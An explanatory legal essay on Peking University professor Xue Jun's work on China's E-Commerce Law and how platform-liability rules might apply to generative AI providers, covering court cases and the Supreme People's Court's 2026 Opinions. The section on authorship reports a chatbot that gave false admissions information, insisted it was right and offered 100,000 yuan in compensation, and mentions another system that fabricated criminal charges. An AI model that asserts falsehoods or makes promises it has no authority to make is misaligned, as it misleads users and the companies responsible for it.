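# Xue Jun on what China's platform law can teach the regulation of AI services

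## Xue Jun and the duties of platforms under the E-Commerce Law

Xue Jun (薛军) is a professor at Peking University Law School who advised China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), on the E-Commerce Law, which governs online trade. The NPC's Standing Committee passed the law on 31 August 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2019. Much of it concerns platform operators, the companies that run online marketplaces where other businesses trade. The law sets out when an operator must pay for harm that a merchant caused, how it must handle complaints about infringing goods, and how it may write and change the marketplace's own rules. A newer question is whether similar rules would suit companies that provide AI models.

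Xue came to the subject from civil law, and Roman law is among his fields. According to Peking University Law School's *Professor Xue Jun, Civil and Commercial Law* (2014), he worked for a year at the intermediate court in Nantong after his first law degree, and joined the Peking faculty in 2005, the year he received his doctorate from Tor Vergata University in Rome. In *中国民法典编纂*, an article on the codification of Chinese civil law, he argued for a code that restates existing law and puts practical use ahead of systematic order. He directs the university's E-commerce Law Research Center and has served as an expert adviser to the NPC's Financial and Economic Affairs Committee, according to the Sino-Italian Center On Administration of Justice's *XUE Jun*. That committee drafted the E-Commerce Law. The Standing Committee read the draft four times between December 2016 and August 2018 and passed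 it by 167 votes to 3, with 1 abstention, by the count in NPC Observer's *E-Commerce Law of the People's Republic of China*.

Xue set out his view of the drafting disputes in *中国の電子商取引立法における主要課題* (薛, 2018), an article based on a lecture in Tokyo in January 2017. The article analyses the first-reading draft, and several of the provisions it discusses changed before the law passed.

### Where a marketplace stands in law

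An online marketplace falls between a shop, which is liable to the buyer for a faulty kettle, and a telephone company, which is not liable when one customer defrauds another over its lines. The marketplace does not own the goods, but it admits the merchants and ranks what they sell. Article 9 of the E-Commerce Law (NPC Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国电子商务法*, 2018) defines a platform operator as an organisation that provides services such as online premises, matchmaking and the publication of information, so that others can trade independently. Under Article 37, an operator that sells on its own account must label those sales clearly and bear a seller's liability for them.

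For harder cases, Xue argued that the law should be based on legal relationships, because business models keep changing. He used ride-hailing as an example. A company with its own cars and drivers is a transport business that takes bookings online, while a company that connects passengers with self-employed professional drivers is a platform. A driver who occasionally shares a journey and splits the cost of petrol is not running a business, so ordinary civil law is enough. Xue also defended a narrow definition of a "third-party platform". Critics feared that it would exclude many companies, but he thought this helped buyers, because a company outside the definition cannot claim that it was only a third party, and a court is likely to treat it as a participant in the sale.

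The same approach limits the safe harbour, which protects an intermediary from damages if it meets set conditions. Xue considered the safe harbour reasonable for a company that merely matches data, but plainly unsuitable for a marketplace that also promotes products and takes a commission on each merchant's sales. In his view, such a marketplace's liability should depend on the role it actually plays.

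Xue also took a platform's size into account. He called companies like Alibaba and JD.com "quasi-public". They were the largest Chinese marketplaces, with millions of traders and annual sales ranging from hundreds of billions of yuan to trillions. He accepted that they should verify merchants' identities, keep records and monitor whether goods and services are lawful. The monitoring duty extends an established civil-law principle that whoever opens a space to the public must keep it safe. Xue thought this duty had limits and should match the operator's capacity to manage and monitor its platform. He also thought that an operator should give the state only the data an investigation needs, and that officials should not use the data for anything else.

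### Liability to consumers: Article 38

The first paragraph of Article 38 applies when an operator knew or should have known that a merchant's goods or services were unsafe, or that the merchant was infringing consumers' rights in some other way. If the operator did not take "necessary measures", it is jointly liable with the merchant. The consumer can then collect the whole loss from either of them.

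The second paragraph covers goods and services that affect life and health, and liability under it does not require knowledge. If a consumer is harmed and the operator failed to check the merchant's qualifications or to meet its duty to keep consumers safe, the operator bears "corresponding liability", which the statute does not define.

Courts have disagreed about what "corresponding liability" (相应责任) means. Ni and Ding (倪 and 丁, 2025), in *电商平台经营者违反安全保障义务的"相应责任"解构*, collected judgments that adopt four readings. The illustrative sums below assume that a consumer has lost 100,000 yuan, the merchant can pay only 40,000, and the operator's failure contributed 30 per cent to the harm.

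| Reading of "corresponding liability" | Most the merchant owes | Most the operator owes | A court that has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 100,000 | 100,000 | Changsha |
| Supplementary (the operator covers what the merchant cannot pay) | 100,000 | 60,000 | Shanghai |
| By share | 70,000 | 30,000 | Harbin |
| Proportional joint (joint, but only up to the operator's share) | 100,000 | 30,000 | Yingkou |

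Supporters of joint liability argue that if an operator is jointly liable under the article's first paragraph for ordinary infringements of consumers' rights, it can hardly owe less under the second, where life is at stake. But the first paragraph requires that the operator knew or should have known of the problem, and the second does not. A legislature could sensibly reserve joint liability for the more blameworthy conduct. The drafting history also counts against the argument, since legislators replaced joint liability with supplementary liability during the readings and the final text of the second paragraph uses neither term.

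Proportional joint liability, which Ni and Ding defend, is the strongest of the alternatives. Supplementary liability lets a careless operator pay nothing whenever the merchant is solvent, and liability by share reduces the debt of a merchant who caused all of the harm. The proportional reading avoids both results. In their example, the operator's contribution is 20 per cent, so the consumer may claim everything from the merchant, or up to 20 per cent from the operator. The merchant and the operator then split that 20 per cent equally, so the merchant finally bears 90 per cent and the operator 10. The weak point is the assumption that the merchant acted deliberately and the operator was merely negligent, since the second paragraph of Article 38 does not mention the merchant's intent.

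*电商平台经营者民事责任设置基础* offers a further reading, in which the operator's liability depends on the type of breach. An operator would be jointly liable if it did not check qualifications or deliberately neglected consumers' safety, while a negligent operator would be liable only for its share.

Xue does not interpret the final wording of Article 38 in either his article or his later talk on platform rules. His principle that the safety duty should match the operator's capacity seems to fit graduated liability better than automatic joint liability, but this is an inference from his earlier work.

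It is unclear how much the dispute matters to consumers. Xiao (肖, 2022), in *信息利益视野下电商平台消费者保护责任立法的完善*, found that the legislation is strict as written, but very few consumers obtain compensation in the decided cases.

### A deposit of 1,000 yuan

One of the exceptions is a case that the Supreme People's Court published on 3 August 2026 as guidance on the first paragraph of Article 38. The state news site 中国网 reported the details in *最高法发布5起依法规范平台经营、保护消费者合法权益典型案例* (2026). In January 2025 a married couple bought a laundry cabinet for 1,566 yuan from a merchant on an online marketplace. The merchant agreed to a return in February and took the cabinet back, but never refunded the couple.

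Marketplaces commonly hold a deposit from each merchant for such situations. This merchant had made more than 340,000 yuan in sales since late December 2024, but the operator held a basic deposit of 1,000 yuan, about 0.3 per cent of those sales and less than the price of the cabinet. The operator's own rules called for larger deposits as sales grew, but it had not applied them. It had also seen repeated complaints. Each time it deducted compensation for a consumer, the merchant withdrew the rest of the money in the shop's account.

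The county court in Deqing, Zhejiang province, ordered the merchant to refund 1,566 yuan with interest. It held the operator jointly liable for the full amount but gave it the right to recover the money from the merchant. The intermediate court in Huzhou dismissed the operator's appeal. The judgment was based on the duty to take "necessary measures". The operator held all the data on the merchant's sales, cash flows and complaints, so it knew or should have known that the merchant was emptying the account to avoid refunds. It should have raised the deposit, demanded an additional deposit to cover the risk, or controlled the withdrawals.

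The E-Commerce Law sets no minimum deposit. If an operator and a merchant agree on one, Article 58 only requires them to specify its amount, management, use and return. The duty to top up the deposit came from Article 38 together with what the operator could see. The operator had neglected its own scale of deposits, which made the failure easy to prove. This reasoning is close to Xue's view that responsibility should depend on the capacity to monitor, although the court did not rely on him.

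Another case in the same group shows the limits of this duty. A buyer paid 1,859 yuan for a counterfeit face cream after a livestream host had promised fourfold compensation. The court held the seller and the livestreaming company liable for 7,936 yuan, but not the marketplace, which had checked the seller's qualifications and disclosed the required information.

### The notice rule

For intellectual property the statute has a separate procedure. Under the notice rule, in Articles 42 to 45, a complaint passes through these stages:

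1. A rights holder sends the operator a notice with preliminary evidence of infringement.
2. The operator must promptly take necessary measures, such as removing the listing, and forward the notice to the merchant. If it delays, it is jointly liable for the additional harm that results.
3. The merchant may reply with a declaration that there is no infringement, again with preliminary evidence. The operator forwards this to the rights holder, who can complain to the authorities or sue.
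4. If the operator does not learn of a complaint or lawsuit within 15 days after the declaration reaches the rights holder, it must end the measures.

A rights holder whose mistaken notice harms a merchant must pay compensation, or double compensation if the notice was malicious. Article 44 requires the operator to publish notices, declarations and outcomes. Under Article 45, an operator that knows or should know of an infringement must act even if it has received no notice, or share liability with the infringer.

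Xue compared the operator's role in the first-reading version to a volleyball setter, who passes the ball for someone else to play. The operator avoided liability by forwarding messages without judging the infringement itself. Supporters thought only an agency or a court could decide that question with authority. Critics replied that a merchant could resume sales after giving only an assurance, while the rights holder spent months in litigation.

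The final law was closer to what the critics wanted than the draft was. Under the draft, the operator had to lift its measures promptly once the merchant gave its assurance. The 15-day wait and the requirement of evidence came later. The draft also made an operator liable only if it "clearly knew" of an infringement. Xue reported that this wording was widely criticised and that legal opinion was moving towards also covering infringements an operator should have known about, which Article 45 now does. Xue did not side wholly with either group. He proposed that platforms set up insurance funds to compensate rights holders first, along with guarantees of payment.

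Other scholars object that the rule still leaves operators too passive. Ma and Xie (马 and 谢, 2019), in *论"通知—移除"规则中网络服务平台的法律责任*, argued that it makes operators remove material mechanically, with little defence against malicious notices. They proposed a duty of care that varies with the type of right, the completeness of the notice and the operator's resources. *《电子商务法》平台责任"管道化"问题及其反思* agrees that operators have become "pipes", but concludes that the safe harbour should remain the basis of their liability. Xue's position is less protective of operators, since he holds that a company earning a commission on every sale has more responsibility than one that only forwards messages.

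### Operators as makers of rules

Operators also govern their merchants through service agreements and trading rules. Articles 32 to 36 regulate this power. An operator must draw up its rules openly, fairly and impartially, and keep them on its home page. Before changing them, it must invite comments there and publish the change at least seven days before it takes effect. A merchant who rejects the change may leave under the old terms. Article 35 forbids unreasonable fees and unreasonable restrictions on merchants' trading, prices or dealings with others. Article 36 requires operators to promptly publish any warning, suspension or termination they impose for breaches of the law.

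Xue had pressed for a provision like Article 35. In 2018 he cited Alibaba's practice of keeping its merchants out of sales campaigns run by rivals JD.com and Vipshop. Both companies had complained to the regulator without getting a substantive answer.

Xue assessed the results in *The online business platform as rule maker and rule enforcer*, a set of slides for the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). According to the slides, operators publish their rules, but public consultation has become a "mere formality", and operators change the rules often and with little constraint. When they penalise merchants, they often fail to explain the facts behind the decision, and the right of appeal is weak. Xue considered consumers comparatively well protected in China and was more concerned about merchants. Competition for buyers leads operators to sacrifice merchants' interests,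 as with the "only refund" rule, which lets a customer get the money back and keep the goods. Some operators have also used their rules to interfere with merchants' freedom to set prices.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Cyberspace Administration of China have responded to these problems with the *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), measures on platform rules in force since 1 February 2026. In Xue's account, operators must now give reasons when they reject comments on a rule change and keep the records for at least three years. They must tell a penalised merchant the facts and grounds for the decision. If software alone handled the merchant's complaint, the merchant can insist on a human decision. The measures also prohibit operators from forcing merchants to grant refunds without returns, join promotions, trade on only one platform or sell below cost.

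### The revision of 2026

The E-Commerce Law is now being revised. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Ministry of Commerce released a draft on 4 July 2026 and took comments until 4 August. Caixin's *China Proposes Sweeping E-Commerce Overhaul to Protect Gig Workers, Counter Foreign Curbs* (2026) reports that the draft adds 10 articles and amends 12, nearly a quarter of the law.

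The largest change for operators is in the penalties. The maximum fine for a serious breach of Article 35 or Article 38 is now 2 million yuan. The draft amendment from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Ministry of Commerce, *中华人民共和国电子商务法（修正草案征求意见稿）* (2026), would raise it to 5 million and allow regulators to suspend the business concerned. For exceptionally grave breaches of certain articles, including these two, it would add a fine of up to 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, or as much as 500 million yuan for an operator with a turnover of 10 billion.

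The draft would also give duties to more companies. It adds order generation to the services that define a platform, and a company that provides only some of those services would bear the duties that match them. An operator that contracts out its duties to another business would be jointly liable with that business for losses to merchants and consumers. Other provisions would give workers a role in governing the market and allow China to retaliate against discriminatory foreign measures.

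The draft would not change the wording of Articles 32 to 36, 38 and 42 to 45. It therefore raises the fines attached to Article 38 without defining "corresponding liability", and it leaves the consultation procedure that Xue criticised to the measures of February 2026.

In July New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) noted in *China's proposed amendments to its 2019 E-Commerce Law* that the Chinese authorities had given no timetable for the final amendments. At a press conference on 20 September, the market regulator promised to speed up the revision and to issue a list of prohibited practices in platform rules, according to Economic Information Daily (经济参考报) in *"十五五"平台经济监管重点明确加快推动电子商务法修改 压实平台企业责任* (2026). Xue is not known to have commented publicly on the draft.

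## Whether rules for intermediaries suit AI service providers

Searches of Chinese-language sources found no article, talk or interview in which Xue discusses the liability of AI service providers, the companies that offer the public a service that generates text, images, audio or video. His likely view therefore has to be inferred from his work on marketplaces.

In terms of Xue's ride-hailing example, a company that answers questions with its own model resembles the transport business, while a website where users share models they have trained resembles the platform. By his reasoning, the two should probably fall under different rules, whatever they call themselves. The company with its own model would also struggle to claim the safe harbour, since it does more than match data.

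A provider would not necessarily have to pay for every harmful output. Xue tied the duty to monitor to an operator's capacity, and no provider has the staff to check each answer before the user sees it. His argument from marketplaces' commissions is also weaker for chatbots, because a monthly subscription costs the same whatever the user asks.

A more basic difference is that a listing is stored on the marketplace's servers, where the operator can inspect it and take it down. An AI output does not exist until someone asks for it, and the model may produce it again the next day for someone else.

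### Three views of the provider

Some Chinese scholars would still keep the notice rule. Article 1195 of the Civil Code contains its general version, which covers all kinds of network services. Xu Wei (徐伟, 2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, holds that the rule applies directly to generative AI because it is a ground of liability rather than an exemption from it. A victim who has no web address to report can identify the content with chat records and screenshots. When a model wrote the text, the procedure no longer includes a reply from the accused user, but Xu Wei does not think this gap is enough reason to reject the rule.

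Xiong Qi (熊琦, 2025) uses analogy to reach a similar result on copyright in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*. Courts in China and elsewhere have long applied the rules for companies that store users' files to new internet services. Xiong accepts that generative AI differs from storage and search in where its content comes from and how it is made, but would still class the provider as a network service provider and apply the same rules.

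The choice between the two routes could matter when nobody has complained. If the notice rule only creates liability, the lack of a complaint does not make the company immune, and a court may still find it at fault on other grounds. An analogy with the safe harbour seems to give the company more protection.

Article 9 of the Interim Measures, China's rules on generative AI services in force since August 2023, gives the provider the responsibility of a "producer of online information content". Chinese internet regulation otherwise uses this term for whoever makes, copies or publishes material online. On this view, a company is responsible for its chatbot's answers much as a newspaper is responsible for the articles it prints. Where personal information is involved, the provider also has the responsibilities of a company that processes it.

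Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report the matter.

However, the Measures are a weak basis for a victim's claim, because they are administrative rules that mostly concern what a provider owes the regulator. Xiong objects that such documents do not clearly separate providing content from providing a service, which leaves courts unsure which body of law to apply. Article 14 also depends on the provider discovering the content, as a rule for hosts would, whereas a newspaper already knows what it has printed. Even *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察* (呉, 2025), which defends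 holding the provider responsible for infringing images, bases its argument on neglect of a duty of care.

A third group thinks that the provider has a mixed role and needs its own rules. Yang Xianbin (杨显滨, 2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, describes the provider as both a producer of content and the manager of a platform, with a duty to review content. A provider that breached this duty would normally bear supplementary liability, as under one reading of Article 38 of the E-Commerce Law, and could recover from the main wrongdoer what it had paid. If it knew or should have known of the infringement, it would be jointly liable and might owe punitive damages. Yang Xianbin would balance this liability with exemptions, including safe harbours for defined types of case.

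*生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构* takes a similar position. It calls the provider a "new type of network service provider" that is liable only when at fault and must respond to complaints and prevent some harms in advance.

### Authorship, foresight and removal

A recent lawsuit tested whether a chatbot's statements count as the company's own. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave inaccurate information about one of the campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's admissions information, it acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan.

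According to 浙江法治报 (2026), the court held that an AI system is not a person in civil law and cannot make a binding promise or act as the company's messenger, agent or representative. The provider was not liable. In *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, an article for the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, Jiang Peishan (姜佩杉, 2026) describes another case about invented content, in which a provider was held liable after its system fabricated criminal charges.

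Liang's case counts against the strongest version of the producer view, since the company had not spoken through its chatbot. But this point is limited, because a promise binds a company only if the company meant to make it, while a false accusation can ruin someone's reputation whether or not anyone intended it. A court can therefore find that the company is not the author and still ask whether it was careless.

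Whether a provider was careless depends on what it could foresee. *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程, 2026) reports that Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's research office, has argued for modest expectations. An output depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt. The provider cannot know every prompt in advance, and there are too many outputs to predict, review and intercept one by one. Once it receives a notice, however, it knows what to look for.

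This is a good argument against reviewing every output, and so against a broad reading of Yang Xianbin's duty. It works less well for predictable classes of output, where the case for some preventive duty is strongest. A company may be unable to predict a particular false sentence about a particular person, but it can easily predict that users of an image generator will ask for famous cartoon characters.

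Removal raises a different problem, because deleting a picture does not change the model that generated it. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构* concludes that notice and deletion fail systematically for generated content. Xu Wei argues that the law requires "necessary measures", of which deletion is only one. For AI, these measures would aim to stop the content from appearing again, and the provider could also warn users or cut off those who had induced it. The duty to prevent a repeat would have a time limit, and its extent would depend on the business model and the state of the technology. Xiong goes further, arguing that if a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, necessary measures could include changing the model's parameters.

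These proposals answer most of the objection, but companies that build a service on somebody else's model remain a difficulty. Such a company can filter prompts and outputs, but it usually cannot change the model's parameters, and a filter that blocks a character's name may miss a description of the character's costume.

### The Ultraman judgment

The Guangzhou Internet Court faced these questions in a judgment of 8 February 2024. The defendant ran a website with a chatbot and an image generator. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that a prompt containing the word "Ultraman" produced pictures of the Japanese superhero of that name. The plaintiff held the licence to the character in China. The defendant had not trained the model, which its website accessed from another company through a software connection.

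The court held that the company had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character. In deciding on damages, it considered whether the company had taken reasonable care, and found that it had no channel for complaints, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. The court ordered the company to take technical measures against further infringing pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan for losses and costs, a sum that 新民周刊 (2025) also reports. The plaintiff had asked for 300,000 yuan. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman material from the training data, because the company had done no training.

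The judgment combines two of the views. The court treated the company as the maker of the pictures when it found infringement, and as a service with duties of care when it considered damages. Those duties are only loosely related to the harm. A complaints channel might have ended the infringement sooner, but labelling the pictures as AI-made would not have prevented the copying.

Applied consistently to the same facts, the three views would probably lead to these results:

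| View of the provider | When the company becomes liable | What it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Network service under the notice rule | When it fails to act on a notice, or if it should have known already | Nothing for earlier pictures if it lacked such knowledge and acted promptly once notified |
| Producer of the content | When it generates the first infringing picture | Damages for all the pictures, whether or not anyone complained |
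| Mixed role, on Yang Xianbin's version | When it breaches its duty to review | What the infringing user cannot pay, or the whole loss jointly if it should have known |

Supplementary liability fits this case poorly. It assumes a main wrongdoer who should pay first, and the plaintiff sued only the company. The notice rule also has a weakness here, because Ultraman is so well known that the parties would soon be arguing about what the company should have known without a notice.

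The small award is easier to defend. In a later article on damages, *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, Xu Wei (2025) argues that a provider is at most negligent when its model generates content that infringes personality rights such as reputation. The content often reaches few people because it appears in a conversation with one user. Xu therefore argues that damages should be modest and should exclude the harm done when somebody spreads the content further.

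Later courts have treated some AI services more like platforms. Ma and colleagues compare the Guangzhou judgment with judgments from Zhejiang and Shanghai. The Shanghai court found that the platform was not at fault and had not indirectly infringed copyright. Ma and colleagues see a consensus among the three courts that a platform does not infringe directly if users upload the data, write the prompts and publish the results, and that it need not screen users' training data and prompts in advance.

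"Consensus" is too strong a word, since the Guangzhou court found that the company itself had infringed. The facts can explain the difference, because the Guangzhou website produced Ultraman from a short prompt, without users supplying pictures of him. When users do supply the pictures, the service is closer to a marketplace, and the ordinary rules for intermediaries fit it better. Xue's ride-hailing distinction would support the same conclusion, though this, like the explanation above, is an inference.

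### Proposals for an AI safe harbour

Other scholars would create a new safe harbour for AI, with conditions that a model developer can meet. Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (黄玉烨 and 杨依楠, 2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*, propose a two-stage version for copyright. In the training stage, a provider could use works without prior permission and would not have to make the model unlearn them. In return, it would disclose information, respect authors who had reserved their rights, contribute to collective compensation and not profit directly from the use. In the output stage, it would handle complaints, remove duplicate works from its data, reduce the model's tendency to memorise them, counter malicious prompts and filter works on request.

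These duties improve on the notice rule because they address the causes of copying. A model is more likely to reproduce a picture that appears many times in its training data, so removing duplicates can prevent infringements that nobody has yet noticed. The condition about profit is harder to apply. If a paid subscription counts as direct profit, most commercial providers would lose the protection.

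In *From Safe Harbours to AI Harbours*, Lin and Guan (2025) start from American copyright law and propose an "AI harbour" with duties that vary by role. A data supplier, for example, would have to disclose where the data came from. Dividing duties by role suits cases like Ultraman, in which one company trained the model and another offered it to the public.

### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

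On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its first general guidance on AI disputes, the 24-article *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), or Opinions. In it, the court instructs lower courts on how to apply existing statutes and favours the notice rule for providers' liability. The drafters reached this rule by analogy, as Xiong did. According to Jiang, they considered infringement by generative AI highly similar to ordinary online infringement in its parties, the values at stake and its setting.

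Article 3 bases liability on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. A court assessing fault should consider how and where the AI is used, how autonomous and transparent it is, and what risks it carries. It should also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and what the user could foresee and control. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told 央视新闻 that a company without fault therefore bears no liability (*新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, 2026).

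Sun Haoliang (孙昊亮, 2026) explains in *规则转译* that riskier uses such as medicine and finance raise the provider's duty of care without changing this basis. Physical products such as self-driving cars come under product liability instead. Personal information may be another exception. Zhu Xiaofeng (朱晓峰, 2026) argues in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* that when AI generates false personal information, a court should presume fault if the defendant is a personal information processor. Article 9 of the Interim Measures gives many AI providers that status.

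Article 7 of the Opinions tells courts to be cautious in finding providers liable, and deals with two situations:

- If a model by itself generates content that violates someone's reputation, privacy or another personality right, the provider is liable if it receives a notice and does not promptly take necessary measures, such as ceasing to generate the content.
- If a user maliciously induces the model to generate infringing content, the user is liable. The provider can be liable too if, after a notice, it does not promptly stop generating the content or block the prompts concerned.

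The notice must contain preliminary evidence of infringement and the rights holder's real identity. As Sun points out, it no longer needs a web address. The measures resemble those Xu Wei proposed two years earlier, although Xu Wei would also accept notices from people other than the rights holder.

Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, a provider that ignores a notice shares liability for the additional harm that follows. In Article 7, the sentence on content that a model generates by itself refers to "the harm caused", so it is unclear whether liability also covers harm done before the notice, which may be most of the harm from a false accusation.

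It is also unclear what happens when an infringement is obvious but nobody has sent a notice, because the Opinions have no article on this. Jiang reports that the Supreme People's Court's judicial committee would not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes a service jointly liable if it knew or should have known of a user's infringement and did nothing. The committee reasoned that companies cannot take profits without responsibility. Article 1197 is easy to apply when a user generates fake nude pictures of a classmate, but harder to apply to an error that the model makes on its own, because there is no infringing user with whom the provider could share liability.

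The Opinions leave more to the judge in copyright cases. The factors listed in Article 12 are the type of service, industry practice, the source of the training data, each party's part in producing the content, the measures taken and the profits made. Liu Yan (刘言, 2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, said a company cannot escape liability merely because AI generated the content, and that liability should match a party's control and duty of care. Xue's capacity principle is similar, although nothing suggests that the court took the idea from him.

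Article 12 also changes who must prove what. The rights holder must show that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of its training data, training process and how the model works. In *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026), Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called this the most significant advance in the copyright provisions because it lets courts look inside the "black box".

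A case like Ultraman would now depend on Article 12. The company's lack of control over the model would help its defence, but it could easily have blocked a famous name, which would count against it. If the plaintiff also sued the developer, the developer would have to explain how the model learned to draw the character. It would remain unclear whether training on the pictures was lawful, because the drafters could not agree on that question and left it out.

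## How far the state should regulate AI services in advance

The Supreme People's Court's Opinions concern lawsuits, which begin after the harm. The state can also regulate in advance by imposing duties that a company must meet before it launches a service or while it runs one. A chatbot company that skips a compulsory safety assessment breaks the law by launching, even if its chatbot never hurts anyone. Under fault liability, the same company pays damages only after a victim proves the harm and the company's carelessness.

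Liability only works if victims notice the harm, can show what caused it and can sue a company that is able to pay. It does little when a million people lose ten yuan each. Duties imposed in advance can deal with such cases, but the regulator has to predict which precautions will matter, and careful companies bear the cost along with careless ones.

### Duties that already apply to platforms

China's gatekeeper duties are in Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. They apply to companies that provide important platform services, have a huge number of users and run complex types of business. Such a company must set up a compliance system for personal information and an independent supervisory body with mostly outside members. It must write fair rules on how businesses on its platform handle personal information, stop serving businesses that seriously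 break the law, and regularly publish reports on its record of protecting personal information.

Yin Yuhan (尹玉涵, 2025) finds in *个人信息守门人的角色定位与制度机理* that Article 58 has had little practical effect because its wording is too abstract. Scholars disagree about which companies it covers and what duties they have. The gatekeeper can be seen as a "quasi-monopolist" or a "quasi-regulator". Yin defends the second view, in which the state relies on a very large platform to help supervise others.

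On that reading, Article 58 would suit a store where outside developers offer AI agents, but hardly a chatbot that hosts no other businesses. A chatbot can be large enough to qualify, since Baidu's Ernie Bot had 300 million users by July 2024, according to a press report cited by Kawashima Fujio (川島富士雄, 2025) in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of China's generative AI rules. A company like Baidu may also count as a gatekeeper because of its other services, and the duties would then presumably cover the personal information its chatbot collects.

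The E-Commerce Law regulates algorithms in two articles. Article 18 requires a business that tailors search results for goods or services to a consumer's interests or habits to offer untailored results as well. Article 40 requires a platform operator to display results in several ways, such as by price, sales or reputation. The operator must also label paid rankings as advertising, one of the duties that Wang Yan and colleagues (王焱, 2018) highlight in *《电子商务法》下电商平台义务及法律责任解读*. *Algorithm Liability in Electronic Commerce Law and Its Improvement* treats these rules as progress but finds them limited in practice.

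Both articles could apply to a shopping assistant on a marketplace, but not to a chatbot that drafts essays. They fit even the shopping assistant awkwardly, because an assistant that recommends a single product has no list of results to sort.

The 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms go further. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other departments issued them, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. A company must tell users that it uses such algorithms and explain their purpose and basic principles. It must also offer a convenient way to turn recommendations off, which CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* presents as a world first. If the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must file details of the algorithm within ten working days of launch, including its type and the company's own assessment of it.

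These provisions apply directly to AI services because they also cover algorithms that generate or synthesise content. Article 17 of the Interim Measures repeats the filing duty for generative AI and adds a safety assessment, again only for services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. By the end of 2024, providers had filed 302 generative AI services, according to Kawashima.

Filing can work more like licensing than registration. Kawashima cites a 2024 Financial Times report that, before a model is released to the public, censors check whether it refuses questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

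### Xue's position

Xue has no known public statement on gatekeeper duties, algorithm filing, a general AI law or the danger of overregulating AI. His closest remarks are about marketplaces. He called Alibaba and JD.com "quasi-public", which is close to the idea of a gatekeeper, and he accepted several duties imposed on such companies in advance, including checking merchants' identities.

In his UNCITRAL slides of early 2026, Xue also listed "soft law" methods from the new measures on platform rules. Operators must regularly consult merchants on major matters, and are encouraged to publish annual compliance reports and commission outside assessments. Regulators may organise expert reviews of the operators' rules. Judging from this, Xue would probably accept advance duties for large AI companies and favour procedures over detailed technical standards. But he also reported that marketplaces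 had turned compulsory consultation into a formality, so he has reason to distrust procedures without enforcement.

### The case for restraint

Lawmakers who write detailed rules early have to choose which risks to address before they know how people will use the technology. If they choose badly, companies spend money on the wrong precautions while the real danger goes unregulated. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, blames "risk anxiety" for demands that China regulate AI early, strictly and across the board. Such demands treat AI as uniform, although systems differ in their stage of development, abilities and uses. The essay traces many of the risks to a mismatch between a system's capability (能) and its intelligence (智), and argues that a law built around a list of risks would miss this.

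Others hold milder versions of this view. Trivium China's *Debates over AI regulation* (2024) reports that Xu Lin, a former official of the state planning agency, warned against overregulating AI. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told China Daily in January 2026 that trying to write perfect rules at an early stage was "unrealistic and potentially stifling". Yao Xu of Fudan University, in Southern People Weekly's *Yao Xu* (2026), recommends legislating in small, fast steps, because a new technology's wider effects may take ten years to show.

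The other concern is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company has to hire lawyers, document its training data and test its model whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. If this costs 2 million yuan a year, a start-up with revenue of 10 million spends a fifth of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of 100 billion spends only 0.002 per cent. Strict rules meant to restrain large companies can therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

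The argument about knowledge is strong against detailed technical rules but weaker against general duties. A duty to keep records or report serious incidents is useful whichever risk turns out to matter, and it helps the regulator learn. The argument about cost applies mainly to uniform duties, because a threshold like the one in Article 58 can exempt small companies.

Experience with marketplaces also suggests that light rules may not help an industry. The lawyer Liu Chunquan (刘春泉, 2026) argues in *电商平台制度如何适应AI发展趋势* that the E-Commerce Law spared platforms the stricter liability of producers and sellers, but that this did not benefit the leading platforms. In some fields, latecomers overtook them with the help of relaxed local supervision and heavy subsidies. This would be a success for competition if the latecomers won by offering better service, but not if they won because their local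 regulators were more lenient.

### The case for acting sooner

Supporters of a general AI law reply that China already has many rules, made one service at a time. It has separate rules on safety assessments, online content, recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. In April 2026 the authorities added measures on human-like AI services, including the companion chatbots that Roeingh describes in *Love, Simulated* (2026). A company that offers such a chatbot may have to comply with all of these rules.

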